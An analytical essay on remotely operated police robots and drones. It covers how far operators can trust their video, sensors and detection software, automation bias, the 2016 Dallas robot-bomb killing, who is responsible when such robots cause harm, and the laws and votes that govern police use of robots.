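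Boston Dynamics lets programs request Spot's images either uncompressed or as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space. A bomb squad could use an uncompressed still to check a wire that looks blurred on video. Enhancing an image can also hide details. The Lemur 2's night-vision mode shows a dark room in black and white, so a pilot looking at a bomb couldn't tell a red wire from a green one without switching on the floodlight.

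The drone's thermal camera has a resolution of only 160 by 120 pixels. If its field of view were 60 degrees wide, each pixel would span about 3.6 centimetres at a distance of five metres, so an 18-centimetre handgun would be five pixels long and a 15-centimetre phone would be four. The operator can compare the thermal picture with ordinary video, except in thick smoke, where thermal imaging is most useful.

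The operator can't check a gas or radiation reading against a picture. Zero on a gas meter could mean clean air, a dead sensor, or a gas that the sensor can't detect. The operator can test the meter on a known sample beforehand, or see whether the reading falls when the robot backs away.

A coloured radiation map is harder to check because software estimates the values between measurements. At Fukushima, the robot Quince measured 9 millisieverts per hour on the first floor and 40 on the third. A map could colour the second floor with the average, 24.5, but a contaminated pipe might make the real figure much higher. The operator needs to see which points the robot measured.

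Three-dimensional maps require more interpretation. Police Magazine reported that the Lemur 2 drone takes more than 570,000 laser measurements a second, which operators can turn into a flat floor plan. The plan should help operators who, like those in Burke's study, struggle to place the robot's view within the whole site. But it leaves out height, so it may not show a loft hatch. Mirrors can also reflect the laser and make the software draw a room that doesn't exist. An operator can check the plan against video only where the drone has filmed.

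Detection software marks and labels objects in the picture, for example by drawing a box around a person, a gun or a pipe bomb. The operator can check a label by looking inside the box, but has to search the whole picture to find something the software failed to mark.

Detections that outside programs send to Spot soon expire, as do the hazards it avoids. A program that requests the robot's list of objects gets only those detected in the last 15 seconds. If a tablet relied on that list alone, the box around a gun could disappear soon after the robot turned away, even though the gun was still there.

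Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, interpret the most. Such a model might reduce ten minutes of video to "two people, no weapons visible". That summary would be true if neither person had a weapon, but also if the camera never showed one person's right hand. An operator can check "two people" against a single image, but checking "no weapons visible" means watching the video again. A useful summary would link each statement to an image and list the areas the camera didn't cover.

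### What is in use and what is on sale

Police robots still depend heavily on people watching video. In 2022, after an attempted kidnapping and a crash, officers in St. Petersburg, Florida, used a Spot robot to see whether a suspect held a weapon, according to Mugglehead, a small trade site. Bloomberg noted that officers can also follow Spot's video on larger screens nearby.

Software performed more of the tasks in tests by Smit's own force, the Dutch police. LiDAR News' *Robotic Dog Spot Enhances Safety in Drug Raids* (2024) reports that the robot explored and mapped a mock drug lab measuring 15 by 20 metres, found hazardous substances and put them in a container. A trial in a mock lab doesn't establish that officers rely on these functions in raids.

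BRINC says more than 900 public safety agencies use its products (DRONELIFE, 2026), but that figure doesn't show which functions they use. In June, BRINC (2026) announced automated mapping and hotspot detection through a partnership with Nova, a software company. The Lemur 2's product page lists no automatic detector of people or weapons, although an agency might run one separately on the drone's video.

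The clearest example of a vision-language model on Spot is in inspection work. Abdullahi reports in *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog 'Spot' to See, Think, and Act* that customers enrolled in Boston Dynamics' AIVI-Learning service have had a version powered by Google's Gemini since 8 April 2026. Boston Dynamics has also extended its visual inspection software to pictures from the robot's body and gripper cameras, according to The Robot Report. The models run on remote servers, and the company can update them without changing the customer's own software, so a site could get different answers from the same picture a few months after testing the system.

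| Function | Confirmed use or trial | Offered for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | Police check for a weapon in Florida | Standard on Spot and the Lemur 2 |
| Gas and radiation readings | Spot at public events; Quince at Fukushima | Sensors for Spot |
| Maps | Dutch police trial | Floor plans from the Lemur 2 |
| Automatic detection | Hazardous substances in the Dutch trial | Hotspot detection for BRINC drones |
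| Vision-language model | Live for enrolled Spot inspection customers | Gemini-powered AIVI-Learning |

Nuclear sites are a natural market for the inspection software, because their staff often need to read the same gauges repeatedly. But neither Quince's radiation meter nor the inspection service's launch is evidence that a nuclear plant uses a vision-language model, and the launch isn't evidence that any police force has enrolled. A department can show what its own robots use by publishing a list of the detectors and models it has switched on.

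Policies can also limit what software may do with a video feed. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Surveillance Impact Report* (2026) proposes using outdoor drones on about 1% of the department's emergency calls. Commanders would watch live video and thermal images but would not be allowed to use the feed to identify individuals. As in New York, the department would keep no recording, so nobody could later check whether a commander or a program had missed someone.

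### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can have an impressive accuracy figure and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose it finds 95% of weapons and falsely flags 5% of harmless objects, and 1 object in 200 is a weapon. In 20,000 objects, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless objects | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
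| Total | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, about 9%, are correct. Harmless objects are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. A room with 40 harmless objects would cause two false alarms on average.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common weapons are where police use the detector. If 1 object in 5 were a weapon, as might happen in a raid on an arms dealer's store, about 83% of the alarms would be correct. If 1 object in 200 were a weapon, as in the original example, half of the alarms would be correct only if the detector falsely flagged no more than about 0.5% of harmless objects, a tenth of the false alarm rate in that example.

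Only about 1 in 3,800 unflagged objects is a weapon, compared with 9% of flagged ones. The software is therefore more useful for deciding where to look first than for deciding that someone is armed. But an officer who sees a red box labelled "gun" may not have time to consider that the alarm is probably false.

Operators who get frequent false alarms can also learn to ignore real ones. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with a simulated drone in which people complied less with alerts from a system that had a high false alarm rate. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more weapons.

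### When people follow wrong prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. It can make an operator accept a wrong label, or overlook an object because the software didn't mark it.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested 17 people as they watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality. As each object came into view, a marker turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it didn't. The participants knew the AI could be wrong and had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether the object was a target. In low light, they were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 43.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

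Adding more people didn't help. Baker and colleagues combined individual answers to simulate teams of eight that decided by majority vote, and these teams were right only 42.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. Everyone had seen the same misleading colour, so they tended to make the same mistakes. A second officer watching the same marked-up video may therefore be a poor check on the first, and one watching the unmarked video would be more independent.

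The experiment has two important limits. Every object had a coloured marker, so the experiment didn't measure how well the participants would have done without markers. The participants also didn't fly the drone, and an operator who could move it closer might have corrected some of the errors.

People did much better in an experiment that asked for their own answer first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the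 public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI could also have helped. Participants failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the trials. Some may have distrusted the advice, and others may have been sure of their first answer.

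The large difference between Baker's results and Kahn's suggests that software should let operators search the video before it marks anything. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but research on breast-cancer screening supports the same conclusion. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 21% of cancers when they used the software to confirm their search and 32% when they used it interactively. A bomb technician who has time could search the plain video first and switch on the boxes afterwards.

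Warning operators that the software makes mistakes may not be enough to help them catch those mistakes. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people online to find a perfect T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the target. In one experiment, telling participants to look out for targets that the AI had missed did not significantly help them find those targets. In another, participants found more of the missed targets after being told that images without a target mattered most, apparently because they searched the unmarked images for longer.

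The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If dismissing a false "gun" label takes four taps on a tablet, an operator who is also driving the robot may leave it there, and the next officer to look at the screen will see an alarm that nobody has rejected.

Most of these experiments used simple tasks and people who had little at stake. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Trained police operators may therefore resist wrong prompts better than online volunteers do, although they have less chance to use their expertise when the picture is poor and they have only a few seconds to decide.

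### Unaided operators miss things too

People also make many mistakes without software. The rescue workers who overlooked human remains in the World Trade Center video were not using any. In Matzen's experiments, people with no AI help found about 74% of the targets. Those with help found nearly all the targets the AI marked correctly, so they did better overall as it became more accurate. But when it missed a target or marked the wrong shape, they found less than 70%.

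Whether software helps overall depends on how often it marks the right thing. Suppose operators find 99% of weapons that the software marks, 60% of those it doesn't, and 74% with no software. If c is the share of weapons that the software marks, it produces a net gain when:

0.99c + 0.60 × (1 − c) > 0.74

This is true when c is more than about 36%, so even a mediocre detector could help operators find more weapons. But they could find more weapons overall and still miss more of one dangerous kind. A detector trained on ordinary handguns may miss a homemade bomb, and its operators would then be less likely to find the bomb than operators without the software. Matzen's simulated AI missed targets that were no harder to see than the others, so the experiments could not measure this danger.

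Soft highlighting, a gentler way of marking objects, may reduce the problem. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) found that it helped people search even when the classifier was weak. In an experiment that 31 people completed, participants stopped searching sooner and, if anything, missed fewer targets. But they were looking for digits in a grid, which is far easier to search than a cluttered room.

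The closest evidence on trained operators is less encouraging. Smith and colleagues had 36 active-duty military personnel, all formally trained to find threats on the seabed, search sonar images with and without software that circled possible targets. When rested, the personnel found about as many of the main targets with the software (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). They also accepted about 27% of the software's wrong prompts and rejected about 22% of its correct ones.

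The participants still found about as many targets after 24 hours awake, but they always had the software in the late sessions, so the experiment can't show whether the software protected them from the effects of tiredness. Their confidence also became a less reliable sign that they were right, so a commander on a long standoff should not treat a tired operator's certainty as confirmation of an alarm.

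Showing that the software gives a net gain on a police robot would require trained operators to search comparable scenes with and without it, using their own robot and its normal video delay. The results should separate weapons the software marked from those it missed, and include false alarms and search time. Some of the objects should be unlike anything in the software's training data.

Such a test needs to be large. If operators found 79% of weapons without software and 85% with it, researchers would need about 640 weapons in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 1 weapon in every 200 objects, that means 128,000 objects per condition. Researchers could shorten the test by making weapons a larger share of the objects, but people find common targets more easily than rare ones, so operators might do better in the test than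 on real calls.

Departments could collect some of this evidence themselves. On calls that allow time, an operator could list what they see in the room before switching on the detector, then record any changes to the list once it is on. Someone would later have to check both versions against the video or a physical search of the room, because the operator and the software could agree and both be wrong.

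## Who is responsible for what a remotely operated robot does

When an operator and a detector are both wrong, somebody still has to answer for the harm. On the simple view, the person who gave the command answers for the result. Pete Blair, who directed a police training centre at Texas State University, expressed this view in Halcli and Frazee's *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (2016), saying, "The officer is responsible for the shot; the commander for the command." If that is right, the fifth premise of safety by command is true, because an identifiable person answers for each act.

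Being responsible for what a robot does can mean several things. Suppose an officer reverses a robot out of a flat and it knocks a man down the stairs. The officer caused the fall, because it would not have happened without the command. The city may be legally liable, in which case taxpayers pay for what the officer did. The officer is to blame only if they could have known the man was there and could have stopped in time. The department owes the man an explanation in any case, because it holds most of the evidence.

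After Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, the public learned within days that the chief had approved it, but waited years for a detailed account of who did what.

### The Dallas killing

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, killed five police officers as a protest march in Dallas was ending. Officers cornered him on the second floor of a community college, where he told them he had planted bombs. After hours of negotiation, they drove a robot up to him carrying about a pound of the plastic explosive C-4 and detonated the charge, killing him. No American police force had killed anyone with a robot before.

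Police Chief David Brown asked his tactical team for a plan that kept officers out of the line of fire, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). Jeremy Borchardt, an officer who specialised in blasting through doors and walls, came up with the idea of a robot bomb. In *Standoff*, Thompson (2020) writes that Borchardt's sergeant at first refused, worried that the blast could injure the team and that the gunman might escape if the device failed. Borchardt argued that the department's orders let officers use any available weapon once deadly force was justified, and the sergeant eventually told the team to start building.

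Brown approved the plan. He asked how much explosive they were using and told them, "Don't bring the building down." In DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb*, he described this as the extent of his guidance.

Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway and watched Johnson through its camera. Johnson had heard that the robot was carrying a phone, and he almost lay down in front of it. Borchardt told WFAA (2021), a Dallas television station, that he pressed the detonator twice and nothing happened. As he pressed it a third time, a teammate pressed a backup detonator, and the charge exploded.

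The officer who proposed the plan and drove the robot may therefore not have fired the charge. That hardly changes who was responsible, because both officers were carrying out the same approved plan. Which officer fired it would matter a great deal if one of them had pressed a button after an order to stop, and investigators would then need a record of both buttons.

Either detonator was meant to set off the charge with a single press, whereas the Pentagon's safety guide now recommends two separate messages. The backup detonator made the charge more likely to explode when officers wanted it to, but it also added a second button that someone could press by mistake.

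### A clear decision and a disputed justification

It is unusually clear who made the decision in Dallas, but people still disagree about whether it was right. Brown, the police chief, said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. Johnson's rifle rounds went straight through the plasterboard walls. Larry Gordon, who negotiated with Johnson from about 30 feet away, still thinks Brown made the right call, and told Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026) that Johnson might have charged the officers again.

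Critics argued that police should have waited, since Johnson was cornered. Borchardt's sergeant had said, "We've got him contained now," although he was arguing for staying close to the gunman rather than waiting him out. The team had rejected firing heavy rifles through the walls partly because they weren't sure everyone had left the building, and Brown later said two students had hidden there all night. A robot could place a charge more accurately than officers could shoot through a wall, but a pound of C-4 indoors still put anyone nearby at risk.

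The law does not set a lower standard for killing by remote control. The ACLU explained after the killing that courts must ask whether the person posed an imminent threat and whether lethal force was a reasonable last resort, whatever the weapon. It accepted that a remotely controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations, but worried that police would use armed robots too often.

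Distance changes what officers have to show to justify using force. An officer who shoots a man pointing a rifle at them can cite the immediate danger to themselves. An operator behind cover has to rely more on what the man might do next, and to whom. In Dallas that argument was fairly strong, because the team was still within range and Johnson had already killed five people. It would have been much weaker if everyone had withdrawn from the building.

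### What the review settled

Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. The grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The prosecutor noted that every police shooting has to go to a grand jury.

The jurors' decision ended the criminal case without a public explanation. They may have thought the killing was plainly justified, or only that nobody could prove a crime.

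In 2016 the Dallas police admitted to Motherboard that they had footage from body cameras and from the robot, then asked the state's attorney general to let them withhold it. Correspondence in *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (2016) shows that the journalist Jacob Silverman requested the robot's video and received incident reports instead. The police also refused requests for transcripts of the negotiations, citing the investigation.

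WFAA asked for the whole file in October 2018, after the investigation had closed. The attorney general sided with the station, but the department did not release most of the video until the first half of 2021. Borchardt's account of the failed detonator appeared that July, five years after the killing.

Sources disagree about which robot the Dallas police used. The day after the killing, a police statement identified it as a Remotec F-5, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016). CNN later identified it as a different Remotec model, the Andros Mark V A-1, which the department had bought in 2008. Documents in MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* suggest that this robot arrived in May 2016. The discrepancy matters little for determining who ordered the killing, but if the robot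 had malfunctioned and hurt an officer, investigators would have had to identify the machine before looking for a fault.

The training materials the police released were seven slides from 2003, none of which covered using a robot as a weapon. A spokesperson told the Dallas Observer that Dallas police can still use the tactic (*7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas*, 2023).

### A bystander behind the door

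In Dallas, officers killed the man intentionally. Responsibility is harder to assign after an accident, especially if software controlled part of the robot's movement.

In a hypothetical case, an officer using a robot to look for a gas leak taps a command that sends it through a door. A trolley blocks the way on the other side. Without a command, the robot steers left around it and knocks over a woman crouching by the wall, who breaks her wrist. The door command had switched off the robot's detection of moving objects, as Spot's does, but the officer's training never covered this.

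The officer started the movement and the software selected the left turn. An engineer decided that the door command should switch off the detection, a trainer left that out of the course, and a commander sent the robot in without checking that the room was empty. All of them helped cause the injury, so it is easy to find a cause but much harder to decide who is to blame.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

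One possible answer is that nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can be responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. Responsibility for an ordinary machine is clearly divided between its operator and its manufacturer. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions for use give the operator control by making the machine predictable.

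In Matthias's main example, a technician on Earth drives a remotely controlled Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Matthias says nobody is responsible for the loss, so society absorbs the cost, as it does with other accidents. A human commands the vehicle throughout, so the example counts against the simple view that whoever controls a robot is responsible for what it does.

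In a second version, the vehicle learns which terrain is easy to cross and steers around the rest, but it falls into a hole again. The operator didn't order that movement, and the programmer can say that the program worked correctly but relied on experience the vehicle gained on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and he thinks it will grow because society won't give up machines that learn.

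The gap is smaller in the bystander case if the robot works like Spot. The network that helps Spot choose its steps was trained in simulation before Boston Dynamics released it, so engineers could test the finished version. Switching off the detection was an ordinary design decision that somebody could have explained in a manual, and only the robot's exact path around the trolley was hard to predict.

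Matthias would reply that testing a neural network doesn't reveal everything it has learned, and that good average performance doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing when it will cause harm. A company that knows its robot hits someone once in every 10,000 doorways can't predict who will be hit next, but it can decide whether to sell the robot, slow it down or warn the buyer. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers.

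*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The second claim is plausible for the Mars vehicle, because a space agency can absorb the loss of one. It is less convincing for the woman with the broken wrist, who still needs someone to pay her medical bills and explain what happened.

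Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple. If he is right, better philosophy won't solve the whole problem, because people with enough control to be responsible can still avoid the consequences.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

The public may also blame someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of a complex system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame.

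One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

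Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One pilot pushed his control stick forward while another pulled back, and the design of the controls kept each from feeling what the other was doing. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

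The operators in both cases made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the public noticed those mistakes first and paid less attention to the people who had designed and managed the system.

Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen wrongly showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, probably because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after an accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

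A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens. Elish also writes mainly about public perceptions rather than court decisions, though the two can overlap. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and its factory-installed automatic braking was off. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

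In the bystander case, the police department might have reassured the public when it bought the robot by announcing that a trained officer would control it at all times. After the accident, that statement would make the officer the obvious person to blame and draw attention away from the decisions of the engineer, the trainer and the commander.

The idea can excuse careless operators if people apply it too freely. An officer who was reading a text message while the robot went through the door should not escape blame just because the software was badly designed. Telling careful officers from careless ones requires evidence of what they could see and do.

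### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions, tracking and tracing, for the kind of control that would make it fair to hold people responsible. Neither condition requires direct manual control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the right human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The officer wanted to find the leak without hurting anyone. A robot that tracked both reasons would have slowed down or stopped in a doorway where it couldn't detect people. This one responded only to the reason for going in, so it failed the tracking condition.

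Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The officer didn't know the detection was off, so the trace can't end with them. It might end with the engineer, who knew about the setting, or with a supervisor who had read the manual and chosen not to mention it. If nobody knew both how the command worked and how police would use it, the department used the robot without meaningful human control, even though an officer gave the order.

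The account also explains why a remotely operated robot can fail the test while a more automated one passes. A robot that always stops for people, and whose supervisor understands its limits, may be under better control than one that an officer steers using delayed video.

The weakness of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions is that they provide no formula for choosing between the reasons a robot should respond to when those reasons conflict. A commander may want the robot to move quickly because gas is spreading, while a woman inside the building wants it to wait. The conditions also require someone who understands the robot, but understanding is a matter of degree. An engineer may know every line of the program but nothing about the building where the robot is working.

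Even so, this account is the most useful of the three for a police department, because it can be acted on before an accident. The department can name the person who must understand each automatic function, test that person's knowledge, and refuse to use a function that nobody understands.

### The records that would settle the case

Investigators would need several kinds of record to decide between these explanations:

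| Record | Question it answers | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and their times | Did the officer order the left turn, or try to stop? | Spot replies to each command with a result that the sending program can save |
| Control ownership | Which program was in charge? | Spot's lease lists the programs that have held it |
| Operator's identity | Who was holding the tablet? | New York's police log the operator and the person who authorised the deployment |
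| Active modes and settings | Was obstacle detection on? | Someone has to save the settings for each mission |
| Video as displayed | What could the officer see, and when? | New York's police keep none; the Dallas robot's footage survived |
| Delays | Was there time to react? | Investigators can calculate them if the robot and tablet both record times |

Boston Dynamics describes the lease's list of programs as an aid to debugging, so a department shouldn't assume it will still be available months later. The list might show that control passed from the tablet to the navigation software, but police would have to log who had the tablet.

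The timing of the video may matter most. Suppose it takes one second, as in the earlier example, for the officer to see a problem and get a command back to the robot:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The robot turns left around the trolley |
| 0.2 s | Its camera captures the woman |
| 0.4 s | She appears on the tablet |
| 1.1 s | The officer presses stop, and the robot hits her |
| 1.2 s | The stop command reaches the robot |

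The officer reacted as fast as anyone could expect but could not have prevented the collision. The robot's own recording would show the woman 0.9 seconds before the impact, so investigators who had only that recording might conclude that an alert officer had more than enough time to prevent it. A recording of the tablet's screen would correct that mistake by showing what the officer saw.

Small clock errors could also shift the blame. If the tablet's clock were 0.3 seconds slow, its log would show the officer pressing stop at 0.8 seconds, well before the collision, and the robot would seem to have failed to respond to the command. If it were 0.3 seconds fast, the officer would seem to have pressed stop after the woman was hurt. Spot synchronises its clock with the controller's at start-up, which should prevent most such errors, but investigators would need to check that the two clocks still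 matched.

Records can show that the detection was off, but not whether a reasonable engineer would have designed the command that way. They also help only if someone outside the department can get them. Dallas police, for example, spent years trying not to release their video of the killing.

### Who could be sued

In the United States, a federal civil rights law, Section 1983, lets people sue state or local officers who violate their constitutional rights. When an officer uses force deliberately, as in Dallas, courts ask whether a reasonable officer in the same position would have used it. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that courts must consider the whole course of events, not only the moment of danger. A court judging the use of a robot bomb would therefore have to consider the hours of negotiation as well as the seconds before the explosion.

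Officers also have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had clearly established. This defence is easier to make when a weapon is used for the first time, because no earlier case will have involved it. A court could still decide that the general rule against killing someone who poses no serious threat was clear enough to deny immunity.

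The woman behind the door would have a weaker civil rights claim than the family of someone police meant to harm. The Fourth Amendment's limits on the use of force by police cover only force that officers apply intentionally, and nobody intended to hit her. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough for a constitutional due process claim either.

A commander is liable under Section 1983 only for their own conduct, not simply for being in charge. Brown's approval of the Dallas plan would count as his own conduct. In the bystander case, sending in a robot to find a gas leak probably wouldn't violate anyone's rights, even if the commander should have checked the room first.

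A city has no qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for its officers' violations. The injured person has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. One missing lesson about a door command would probably not meet that standard, but repeated collisions that the department ignored might.

The woman's best claim against the city would probably be for negligence under state law, which varies by state. Texas allows claims against cities for injuries from an employee's negligent use of motor-driven equipment, which could plausibly include a robot. The state limits damages to $250,000 per person and gives cities extra protection in emergencies. Claims against federal agencies follow different rules, so someone injured by an ICE robot would usually have to sue the United States under the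 Federal Tort Claims Act.

She could also sue the manufacturer under product liability law, which recognises three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect means this particular robot differed from its design, for example because of a loose wire. A design defect means the whole model was unreasonably dangerous, and in many states she would have to show that a safer design was practical. The third kind is a failure to warn, but if the manual clearly stated that the door command switched off the detection, the manufacturer could argue that the department should have passed that information on.

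The manufacturer would have a stronger defense if the department had installed its own navigation software, because the company could argue that someone else had changed the product. In Dallas, a claim against the manufacturer would have had little chance because the robot did what the police wanted. But the company could not easily have said that it never imagined an armed robot, since CNN found that the company sold a mount for a 12-gauge shotgun.

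*Regulating Police Robots* considers whether laws on officers' conduct could extend to their robots. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, suggests strict civil liability when an autonomous police robot uses lethal force by mistake, so that victims' families would not have to prove carelessness. This would partly close Matthias's gap by compensating families without settling blame. But it would not help the woman behind the door, because an officer was operating the robot and it wasn't using lethal force. A broader rule could make the agency pay for any injury its robot causes to a bystander, and leave the agency to recover the money from the manufacturer if the design was at fault.

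Until such a rule exists, assigning more fault to the operator can reduce the victim's compensation. Suppose a Texas jury sets the woman's damages for her broken wrist at $1 million and puts half the fault on the officer and half on the manufacturer. The city would pay its maximum of $250,000 and the manufacturer $500,000, so she would receive $750,000. If the jury put 90% of the fault on the officer, the city would still pay $250,000, but the manufacturer would owe only $100,000, so she would receive $350,000.

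## Laws and rules that require a human operator

A lawsuit can only divide the cost of an injury after it happens, but legislators and police chiefs can act earlier by forbidding a robot to do certain things unless a person commands them. Few rules on police robots contain such a ban. Most regulate the person driving the robot, on the assumption that there is one.

The Oakland Police Department's order on robots, *DGO I 26*, describes them as "remotely controlled by humans" under the heading "How the System Works". If Oakland bought a robot that could patrol alone, this description would be out of date, but no officer would have broken a rule. The order also has a rule that only trained and authorised operators may use the robots, but such an operator could start a recorded route, put down the control tablet and still comply.

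US rules for small drones come closer to requiring an operator. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules, every flight needs a remote pilot in command who can direct the aircraft, and one person can't pilot two drones at once without a waiver. But the agency does not regulate flights inside buildings, so aviation law doesn't require a pilot when police fly a drone indoors. Ground robots have no equivalent federal rule.

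### California's approval law

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, controls how police acquire and use robots. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481*, an agency needs its governing body's approval before it can fund, acquire or use "military equipment". For most city police departments, the governing body is the city council. The council must adopt a written policy by ordinance and review it every year. The policy must set out the equipment's capabilities and authorised uses, and the training operators need.

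The California Department of Justice's *Guidance re* (2024) lists "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles" as military equipment, so the category includes unarmed bomb robots from civilian manufacturers.

The phrase "remotely piloted" determines which vehicles need approval. It does not require a person to pilot them, and it's unclear whether it covers a robot that pilots itself.

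On a strict reading, police need the council's approval only for vehicles that are both unmanned and remotely piloted. They could therefore buy the K5 security robot without asking the council, because it patrols a set route without anyone steering it. A bomb robot steered with a joystick would need a public vote.

On a looser reading, "remotely piloted" describes a type of vehicle, whether or not someone is steering it at the time. Spot would stay on the list while it followed a recorded route, because an operator can also drive it from a tablet. This is the better reading for Spot because a law about acquiring equipment has to classify a machine before anyone switches it on, and it would make little sense for the classification to change whenever the operator stopped steering. The argument is weaker for a robot with no manual controls.

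A council could get around this problem by adding autonomous robots by name, because AB 481 also covers any other equipment that a governing body or state agency decides needs more oversight. But the council would first have to know that the police wanted one, and it would normally find that out through the approval process.

California changed the definition of military equipment in September 2024, according to the Los Angeles Police Department's *Assembly Bill 481*. The change did not add the word "autonomous" to the definition's first entry.

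Whether the law applies also depends on who owns the robot. The statute's definition of a law enforcement agency, reproduced in a City of Santa Clara council document, covers police departments, sheriffs, district attorneys and county probation departments, but not fire departments. A police bomb squad may therefore need a public vote to buy a Spot that a fire department's hazardous-materials crew could buy without one.

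### San Francisco's vote on lethal force

AB 481 led to the best-known American vote on robots and force. In 2022 the law required the San Francisco police to submit a policy covering the robots they already owned. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft barring robots from using force against any person. The police replaced it with one that let them kill with a robot if the threat to life was imminent and outweighed any other option.

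The board approved an amended version on 29 November by eight votes to three. It would have required officers to first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these wouldn't work. Only a few senior officers could have authorised the robot's use. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with explosives, as Dallas police did in 2016.

Protests and national news coverage followed. On 6 December the board reversed itself and barred the police from killing with robots, but it also sent the question back to a committee, which left open the possibility of another vote.

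The withdrawn policy would have required a person to make the decision to kill and limited who that person could be. Most police robot policies have less specific requirements for human control. Opponents still rejected the policy because they objected mainly to police using robots to kill, regardless of who gave the order.

### Whether distance makes force easier

Civil-liberties groups argue that distance makes force easier to use. An officer who attacks an armed man in person risks being shot, which is a strong reason to wait, talk or withdraw. A robot removes that risk, so police may use force in cases where they would once have waited.

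Police reply that distance also removes a reason to shoot. An officer behind cover doesn't have to fire in self-defence, and a robot can carry a phone to a suspect or draw his fire, as the Massachusetts State Police robot did in Hyannis. San Francisco's police said they would use a robot to kill only in extreme circumstances, to save innocent lives.

Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the robot is armed. An unarmed robot gives officers time, while one carrying explosives also lets them kill without leaving cover. The police reply is therefore a good argument for sending in robots but a much weaker one for arming them.

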